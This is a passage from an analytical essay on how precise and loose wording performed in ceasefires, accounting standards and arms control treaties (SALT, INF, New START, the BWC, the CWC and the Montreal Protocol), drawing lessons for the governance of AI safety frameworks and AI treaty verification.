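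She used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that fighting resumes in each period if it hasn't already. If that chance were 2% a month under a weak agreement and 1% under a strong one, about 30% of the weak ceasefires and 55% of the strong ones would still hold after five years. The method can also include ceasefires that haven't broken down, by treating them as having lasted at least until now.

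Ceasefires are hard to compare because different wars produce different agreements. States may sign strong agreements only when they already intend to keep the peace, which would be the selection effect that Downs and colleagues described. But the bias can also go the other way, because states usually invest more in keeping the peace where it is hardest to keep. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a simple comparison.

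| Ceasefires that last ten years | Strong agreement | Weak agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Between bitter enemies | 8 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| Between milder rivals | 4 of 4 | 12 of 16 |
| All | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Strong agreements do better than weak ones both among bitter enemies and among milder rivals, but slightly worse overall, because most of them were between bitter enemies. A doctor who takes the sickest patients can have worse overall results for the same reason.

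Fortna therefore controlled for conditions that affect the chance of peace whatever the agreement contains, including how decisive the victory was, how costly the war had been and how the two sides compared in power. Even with these controls, peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. But she could control only for what she could measure. If leaders who were privately determined to avoid another war also signed stronger agreements, their determination explains some of the longer peace.

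The measures that mattered were demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees from other states, peacekeeping, and joint commissions for settling disputes. A demilitarized zone is close to a bright-line rule because it usually follows a boundary on a map, and soldiers on the wrong side of it are hard to explain away. The other three bring in people who can respond when something goes wrong. Fortna's result is therefore good evidence that the content of an agreement matters, but weaker evidence that precision does.

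Peace Science Digest's *Exploring the Complexities of Peace Agreement Design* summarizes work by Lounsbery and DeRouen (2018), who found that civil war peace agreements with more provisions were more likely to fail and to be followed by renewed fighting. Mediation and armed intervention on the government's side were both associated with more comprehensive agreements, so some of the long texts may come from conflicts that were already harder to settle. Each extra provision may also have given the parties another promise to break. The number of provisions doesn't measure how exact the wording is, since a short agreement could consist of one very clear line.

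### Who was checking

The studies conflict less when we consider who would check the result. Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the audit committee, the board members who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee led executives to report less aggressively under the precise standard but made no difference under the looser one.

Loose wording still needs a judge. An executive who has met a 90% test can show the arithmetic to anyone who complains, but one who has decided that a lease doesn't amount to "substantially all" of a purchase has to defend that opinion to a regulator or a court. The prospect of that review probably gave the loose standard some of its force, leaving the committee little to add. A company that voluntarily promises "appropriate" safeguards faces no similar review.

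Jamal and Tan studied experienced financial managers who had an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet, and varied both the standard and the auditor. The looser standard restrained the managers only when the auditor judged leases by the purpose of the standard. An auditor content with a technical defense would presumably accept one under either wording. This matters for the companies that signed the September 2026 accord with the White House, because each hires its own auditor.

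Australian nursing home regulation let inspectors decide what loose standards such as dignity required, but strictly checked how they reached their conclusions. If a home appealed against enforcement, the inspection team had to show a review panel its worksheets, with the good and bad points it had noted on every standard. The European Code of Practice strikes a similar balance.

Evidence from ceasefires suggests that the outsider doesn't have to be as powerful as a court. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna, 2004) found that peace lasted longer where international personnel arrived than where the two sides had to keep it alone, although peacekeepers between states have usually been too few to stop a determined army. A joint commission, which may include no outsider, lets the two sides ask whether a shooting was an accident before one of them retaliates. OpenAI and The Midas Project had no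 comparable place to take their dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so they argued about the framework in the press.

Loose wording works worst when the stronger party also interprets it. Braithwaite and Braithwaite, who favor broad standards as much as anyone in this literature, warn that without some community among the people concerned, standards lead to "unchecked domination". Australia's inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each nursing home, talked to residents, and had to justify their ratings to the managers. The outside assessors OpenAI began to admit in November 2026 are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they work there at the company's invitation.

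## Nuclear arms treaties: counted limits, loopholes and inspection

A demilitarized zone works partly because anyone with binoculars can see a soldier on the wrong side of it. When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear weapons, they looked for rules whose violation would be similarly easy to see. Three of their treaties limited launchers, missile range and warheads. Abbott and colleagues rate such treaties high on obligation and precision but low on delegation, because no court interprets them.

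### SALT I and the warheads it left out

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on offensive weapons in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The *Interim Agreement* (1972), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers on land, mostly silos, for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. It allowed the United States up to 710 launch tubes for missiles on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. It was to last five years.

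The SALT I negotiators chose to limit launchers because each side could count them without the other's help. Silos take a long time to dig and are easy to photograph from space. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that SALT I succeeded, after talks on a similar freeze failed in 1964, because satellites had improved. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers, and no inspector had to enter either country.

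The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and satellites could not show how many were under the nose cone. Engineers had recently learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. A country with 1,000 silos and one warhead on each missile could go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 by switching to missiles that carried three. The other side's satellites would still show 1,000 launchers, and the country would be in full compliance.

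Putting several warheads on each missile made the weapons more dangerous as well as more numerous. A warhead that hits a silo destroys every warhead on the missile inside, so an attacker could destroy six warheads with one or two. Each side therefore had more to gain from firing first.

The United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, before SALT I. The agreement limited the number of missile launchers but still let both sides put more warheads on each missile. The two governments soon tried to close this loophole. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on the history site Atomic Archive, they agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could have multiple warheads.

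### What is a heavy missile?

The 1972 agreement also banned converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. This mattered to the Americans because a bigger missile can carry more warheads. But the two delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the day of signing, the American delegation said that it regretted this and that it would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service on either side.

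The Soviet delegation had not accepted the definition, so the Soviet Union had no duty to follow it. Three years later it was putting a new missile, which the Americans called the SS-19, into silos that had held the light SS-11. The SS-19 was much larger and carried up to six warheads. American officials raised the matter in 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, the two countries' joint body for compliance questions. The State Department later conceded that the missile had not violated the agreement.

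The parties had agreed that modernization would not "significantly" increase the dimensions of the silos, and the Soviet negotiator accepted the American reading that this meant no more than 10–15%. That did not settle whether both width and depth could grow by that much. A silo that is 15% wider and no deeper has 32% more volume (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32), while one that is 15% wider and 15% deeper has 52% more. An unchanged silo could also hold a larger missile if the missile fitted more tightly.

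In November 1975, an American draft of SALT II, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed the definition of a heavy ICBM as unresolved. The two sides settled that definition and the limit on enlarging silos in the final treaty, which they signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified. It capped increases in silo volume at 32% and defined a heavy missile as one that weighed more or could lift more than the heaviest light missile already in service. That missile was the Soviet SS-19, so the Soviet Union had in effect raised the threshold by deploying it.

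The United States signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in 1972 knowing that the two sides had not agreed on what a "heavy" missile was. It did much the same with mobile launchers, dropping its demand for a ban and stating that it would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Chayes and Chayes describe negotiators who leave a gap where they can't agree. Here the United States also recorded how it wanted to fill the gap, but this did it little good.

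### A ban by range, with inspectors

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the weapons that worried Europe in the 1980s, because intermediate-range missiles were smaller than ICBMs and rode on vehicles that could move at night. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 therefore combined an exact ban with inspections on the ground. It prohibited all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. The upper limit left no gap between the INF Treaty and SALT II, which had defined an ICBM as a missile that flies farther than 5,500 kilometers.

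The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991, according to Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The United States destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Downs and colleagues warned that states often promise only what they would have done anyway. That objection is weak here, because both sides had built many of these missiles recently and at great expense. But the Soviet leadership wanted a less costly arms race by then, so the treaty's wording doesn't fully explain the reductions.

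Disagreement over inspections almost prevented the treaty. Coe and Vaynman use the negotiations to support a general theory of why states so seldom agree to limit arms. In their theory, monitoring must reveal enough that a state expects to lose by cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to use what it learns for an attack or an arms race of its own.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions interact in a simplified version of their model. Suppose a secret weapons program costs 1, has a 20% chance of success within a year, and would bring the cheater a gain of 30 if it succeeded. The expected gain from a year of cheating is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. The agreement is worth 10 to the cheater, which loses that value if monitors catch the program or if the program succeeds and everyone sees the weapon. If monitors have a yearly chance *p* of catching the program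 before it succeeds, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*). This equals the expected gain when *p* is 37.5%, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is lower.

Satellites alone might offer a 10% chance of detecting cheating, which is too low. Inspectors could raise it to any level, but at some point they would also be mapping the country's defenses. If that point came at 30%, no agreement would be possible. If better procedures moved it to 50%, any chance of detection between 37.5% and 50% would suit both sides. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

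In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realized they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. In the second round, from 1985, the Americans suggested access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both sides knew this would miss some violations but thought it would catch enough.

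By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs, but it went on obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials read his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this contributed to the 2003 invasion. More exact wording about what Iraq had to give up would not have helped.

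### Catching a breach and stopping it

The INF Treaty's regular inspections ended in 2001. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729, and it repeated the accusation every year until 2018. Russia denied the accusation and made others of its own, including that American missile-defense launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. It said the 9M729 could fly no farther than 480 kilometers, below the 500 kilometers at which the treaty's ban began.

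Inspectors cannot tell a missile's range by looking at it, so the dispute centered on flight tests. The INF Treaty let a country test a missile over longer distances from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, which the ban did not cover. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible on its own, but if Coats was right, together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Ukrainian officials told Reuters in October 2025 that Russia had been using the 9M729 against their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers.

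The exact limit helped the United States make its case, because the dispute was about how far one missile flew. A ban on "destabilizing" missiles would have led to an argument about what is destabilizing. But the United States spent about five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance and failed. It had destroyed its comparable missiles, so it had none left to bargain with. The U.S. Department of Defense said that its new land-based missiles were at an early stage because the country had scrupulously complied with the treaty.

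Sceptics of arms control think this problem is general. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to denounce violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In this case it denounced the violation five years in a row, so the weakness was in the response. The injured party's main remedy under such a treaty is to leave, which frees both sides from the limits and lets the violator keep what it has built. The United States suspended its compliance on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*.

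### The clause for leaving

The United States left the INF Treaty under a clause that appears in nearly the same words in SALT I and New START. It lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The withdrawing state alone judges whether the events are extraordinary. In the United States, the president can decide this without consulting Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. SALT I and the INF Treaty required six months' notice, and New START required three.

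On paper, then, a treaty limit that looks absolute requires a state either to keep the limit or to announce its withdrawal and wait. This weakens the obligation, but only partly, because the notice must come before the change and gives the other side months to prepare or negotiate. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets an AI developer change its safety framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later. Under a six-month notice rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard in the same month that the standard began to apply.

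Governments have also tried to be more specific than the clause by saying in advance what would count as extraordinary, but in two cases the event they named occurred and they did not withdraw in response. In 1972 the American delegation warned that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years could justify leaving the missile-defense treaty, which the two sides signed on the same day as SALT I. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the missile-defense treaty until 2002, when it left for other reasons. The Soviet Union had likewise said that an American exit from that treaty would be grounds to abandon START I, a 1991 agreement on long-range weapons. When the United States left, Russia stayed in START I.

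### New START and the bomber that counts as one

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited warheads, which SALT I had not. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and a total of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty also limited each country to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large reserve of empty launchers to fill in a crisis.

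New START counted the warheads actually on board each missile. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). In *Is 720 the new 700?*, Lewis (2010) guessed how the force that the Pentagon announced that spring might add up to exactly 1,550 counted warheads. The table compares his guess with two other ways of counting the same weapons.

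| | Missiles or bombers | Warheads under the treaty's rules | Warheads on board on an ordinary day | Warheads if every bomber is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 420 | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Submarine missiles | 240 | 1,070 | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| Bombers | 60 | 60 | 0 | 960–1,200 |
| Total | 720 | 1,550 | 1,490 | 2,450–2,690 |

The United States planned a force with 20 more missiles and bombers than the limit of 700, which puzzled Lewis. It later settled on 400 ICBMs instead of 420.

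The rule exists because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers (the zero in the table), so an inspector who counted the weapons on board would find none. The negotiators could have counted the weapons in storage, which would have meant opening the bunkers to inspection, or assigned each bomber a realistic load. Instead they counted each bomber as one weapon, which made the arithmetic exact but the total misleading. The Arms Control Association calls this choice arbitrary.

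The size of the treaty's reduction therefore depends partly on the baseline and the counting rules. Its limit of 1,550 warheads is about 30% below the 2,200 that an earlier treaty allowed. But the earlier treaty set a range of 1,700 to 2,200, and New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* points out that a country at the lower end would have had to remove only 150, or less than 9%. Under the bomber rule, it might not have had to remove any.

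A country at its limit could have exploited the rule by building more bombers, since each counted as one warhead toward the 1,550 but could carry up to 20 weapons. Neither the United States nor Russia did so on a large scale. Bombers are expensive, each counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and they are too slow to be good for a surprise attack. A crude counting rule does less harm when the weapons it undercounts are hard to add in large numbers. SALT I, by contrast, limited missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, which were the cheapest weapons to add.

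### Eighteen inspections a year

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The two countries exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design as long as inspectors could still count them, a solution similar to the sensor at the missile factory. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its factory at Votkinsk.

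Ten inspections a year among hundreds of missiles would probably have exposed cheating on a scale large enough to matter. If a country put extra warheads on one missile in ten and inspectors chose ten missiles at random each year, the chance that they would miss every overloaded missile would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, in one year and about 4% over three years. A country that overloaded only two or three missiles might have escaped notice, though.

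Both countries announced that they had met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said that it would keep to the limits. The following month, a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, Associated Press). The United States could still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite. The limit of 1,550 warheads was as exact as before, but the United States again had to rely on its own intelligence for the number of warheads on each missile.

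### After the limits

The treaty could last until February 2026 at most. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did too. The United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on their long-range weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The next day the American official Thomas DiNanno said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. China was not a party, and its arsenal had grown to more than 600 warheads. The limit of 1,550 was still clear, but it did not cover every country that now mattered to Washington.

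After New START ended, the United States and Russia reportedly made a looser handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were holding no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In July the Russian envoy Gennady Gatilov had said that the United States had not officially announced any increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to make one (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Гатилов*, 2026). New START never limited warheads in storage, so either country can put them back on existing missiles. Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, argues that the Trump administration would be right to do this.

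Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without saying when it would start. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Two days later Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposed a more exact but no more binding pledge. Each of the three leaders would promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two did. By the latest available counts, the United States had 659 and Russia 540 in 2022, and China had about 492 in 2025. Countries could check the totals by satellite, without inspectors. The pledge is shallow by the measure of Downs and colleagues, because all three countries already keep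 it. Its value depends on how many missiles China would otherwise build, which nobody outside the Chinese government knows. It would also leave warheads uncapped, as SALT I did. Lewis admits this and says the aim is to allow time for talks.

Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, recommends nearly the reverse, a binding treaty between the United States and Russia that focuses on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. The two proposals need different legal forms. Lewis recalls that in 2009, when START I was about to expire, Moscow rejected an American idea for a short political pledge partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors.

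### Applying this to AI

Governments are a long way from a comparable treaty on AI. The Korea Times reports that Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, which is a very imprecise commitment. A few researchers have nevertheless asked what nuclear arms control implies for AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies that also covers chemical and biological weapons, concludes that verification would be essential, and mentions on-site inspections and access to code and data centers as possible methods.

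Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that rivals would find this hard to accept. An inspector who reads a developer's code learns much of what a competitor would want to steal. AI also has many civilian uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to curb a costly military competition without giving up a valuable technology. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which were easy to distinguish from civilian ships. They failed to limit military aircraft because factories that made commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers.

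Computer chips may be easier to inspect than code. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that if AI development relies on thousands of highly specialized chips, then with enough preparation, verifying an agreement could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors solved. Inspectors would need secure, affordable ways to check how a developer had used its hardware without exposing private information. Governments would also have to set up a partial verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that let them extend it quickly once they had the political will. The INF negotiators agreed on inspections that both sides accepted in 1987, seven years after their talks began.

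## Treaties that list substances: biological weapons, chemical weapons and ozone

Nuclear negotiators knew fairly well what they were limiting, because a new missile takes years to develop and the other side usually sees the test flights. But a new poison or germ can exist in one laboratory for years before outsiders hear of it, and an industrial chemical thought harmless can turn out to be destroying the ozone layer. Drafters who list dangerous substances therefore have to expect the list to go out of date.

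Three treaties dealt with this problem differently. All three are legally binding.

| | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or limit | Germs and toxins with no peaceful justification | Toxic chemicals held for a forbidden purpose | Production and consumption of named chemicals |
| List | None | Three schedules, which decide what inspectors watch | Annexes, which decide what the treaty covers |
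| Keeping up to date | The wording already covers new germs | Members can change the schedules without ratification | Members can tighten limits without ratification, but not add chemicals |
| Checking | No inspectorate | International inspectors | Countries report their own figures to a committee |

### Biological weapons: no list and no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended a 1925 agreement that had banned only the use of such weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. This wording lets a vaccine company keep a few vials of anthrax, but a warehouse full of it would be very hard to justify. The ban also covers germs that nobody had imagined in 1972, so genetic engineering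 has not made it obsolete.

The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention leaves unclear how much of an agent a country may keep for peaceful purposes, and the drafters set up no body to decide. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign inspectors had no right to investigate. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The United States had given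 up its own biological weapons program in 1969, so the treaty had little to do with its compliance.

A list of germs would probably not have changed any of this. Soviet scientists were making weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, which any list would have included, and tonnes of weapons-grade smallpox had no peaceful justification under any reading of the treaty. The Soviet government broke the treaty and lied about it rather than exploiting a loophole in the text.

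Negotiators in the BWC Ad Hoc Group spent the second half of the 1990s trying to add declarations and site visits to the treaty. Progress was slow, and one draft carried a note that the text did not imply agreement on its scope or content. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's compromise version, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of American drug companies and American defenses against germ warfare. The talks collapsed. Coe and Vaynman's dilemma about inspections is especially severe for biological weapons, because the same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and an inspector who learns enough to tell the difference may also learn how the company makes its product.

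NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members are still discussing compliance and verification, one of seven subjects before a working group that had only five negotiating days left after its August session. The group's recommendations go to a conference in 2027.

### Chemical weapons: a purpose and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans weapons by purpose, and it adds a list of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, publishes its definitions. Under these, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities "consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against poisons.

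Chlorine shows how the two parts work together. A city can keep 50 tonnes of it to disinfect drinking water. If the country's government drops a barrel containing 100 kilograms of it on a village, that chlorine is a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the treaty's schedules.

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention sort chemicals into three groups, from nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, to industrial chemicals that factories make in bulk. Countries have to declare what they do with listed chemicals, and inspectors visit the plants. The annex that contains the schedules, which the Parliament of Canada has published with Canadian legislation, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". *Annexure on Chemicals*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), includes past use as a weapon among the criteria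 for the third schedule. Chlorine would meet that criterion, but listing it would overwhelm the inspectors with declarations from water companies.

The purpose clause is vaguest where it permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control". In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Members argued for years about whether the treaty allowed this. They had a conference where they could settle what the words meant, and in 2021 they voted there to treat spraying such drugs into the air as inconsistent with law enforcement, with Russia among those opposed.

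### Declared weapons and hidden ones

The United States destroyed the last munition in the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. Inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

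The treaty also set an exact deadline. Members had ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia and the United States both missed the extended deadline, the United States by more than 11 years. Both clearly broke the rule, but they eventually destroyed their declared stocks, as the treaty intended. The United States might have destroyed much of its stockpile even without the treaty, since Congress had ordered most of it destroyed in 1985, before the treaty existed.

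Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. It declared 26 sites, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped to destroy all of the declared chemicals. On paper Syria had complied fully, but President Bashar al-Assad's government had chosen what to declare.

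The inspectors found gaps in Syria's declaration and had held 22 rounds of consultations with Syria about them by November 2019, according to CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). In 2021 OPCW members took away Syria's vote, a penalty they had never imposed before, after the organization found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, complained that violations had gone on for nearly a decade without adequate accountability.

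Proof of the hidden weapons came after Assad fell in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors more than 60,000 pages of documents, and in May 2026 the inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Members gave Syria its vote back in July, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). By September inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).

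Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. Members never used this stronger tool against Assad, and nobody used it at all in the treaty's first 25 years.

### The Novichok agents

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*). The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War, and it was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

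The purpose clause covered the Novichok used in the attack even though the treaty did not list it, so countries could call the attack a breach without changing the treaty. But they had no specific duty to declare Novichoks, and inspectors were not looking for them at the plants they visited.

Members can change the schedules much more easily than the treaty itself. Under *Article XV Amendments*, a single vote against an ordinary amendment blocks it, and if it passes, every country that voted for it must ratify it. A change to the schedules goes to the Executive Council, a smaller group of members, which has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, it passes. It normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified of the approval, so the process can take about a year.

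The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to the schedules on 16 October 2018. The Council agreed in January 2019, but Russia objected in April, which sent the question to the full conference. Russia had also proposed adding five families, but the Council rejected that proposal because of doubts about the fifth. Russia revised it, and the conference adopted both proposals in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, had delayed the change but could not block it. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* notes that members had never updated the schedules before.

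OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) lists whole families of chemicals, each defined by a shared structure that allows carbon groups of different sizes at four positions. Counting only unbranched chains, the first family contains 11 × 55 × 11 = 6,655 chemicals, and branched or ring-shaped groups add many more. In Canfil's terms, this is a general category with a sharp boundary, and a chemist can't avoid it by making one of the chains slightly longer.

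A chemist could still change the structure. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a Novichok that the new entries did not cover. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*, the 2019 changes had concentrated on agents with one type of chemical branch, and the Novichok in this case apparently had another. The purpose clause again banned a weapon that was missing from the schedules. The EU's AI Act similarly lets officials designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

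Neither part of the treaty stopped the people who used the poison. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Novichok used in 2018 and another chemical thought to have killed Navalny in 2024.

### Ozone: percentages and dates

The Montreal Protocol limits named chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It has no ban based on purpose. The most important chemicals it limited in 1987 were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents.

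Each chemical has a weight based on how much ozone it destroys. Suppose a country used 60,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1986, with a weight of 1, and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8. Its baseline is (60,000 × 1) + (50,000 × 0.8) = 100,000 weighted tonnes. The limits apply to this total, so the country can stop using CFC-113 in its electronics factories first and keep using CFC-12 in its refrigerators for longer.

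The 1987 text required developed countries to freeze their consumption, then cut it to 80% of the 1986 level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. Members tightened these limits in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how many weighted tonnes the imaginary country could have used under each version.

| Year | 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
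| 1996 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 405,000 | 145,000 | 25,000 |

Two meetings removed about 94% of what the original text would have allowed in those six years. Exceptions remained for a few essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop.

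The adjustment procedure allowed the members to act this quickly. They first seek consensus, and if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries. The decision binds all members, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, under a clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The Copenhagen adjustments were in force within ten months. By contrast, California can change its compute threshold only by passing a new law.

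An adjustment can be very short. In 1995, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, members changed "three point one" to "two point eight" in the limit on HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. The limit is a country's 1989 HCFC consumption plus that percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption. For a country that consumed 2,000 weighted tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 of CFCs in 1989, the limit fell from 5,100 to 4,800 weighted tonnes.

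The procedure works only for chemicals already on the list. To add a new one, members have to amend the Protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They did this in 2016 for HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, so they weren't on the original list, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

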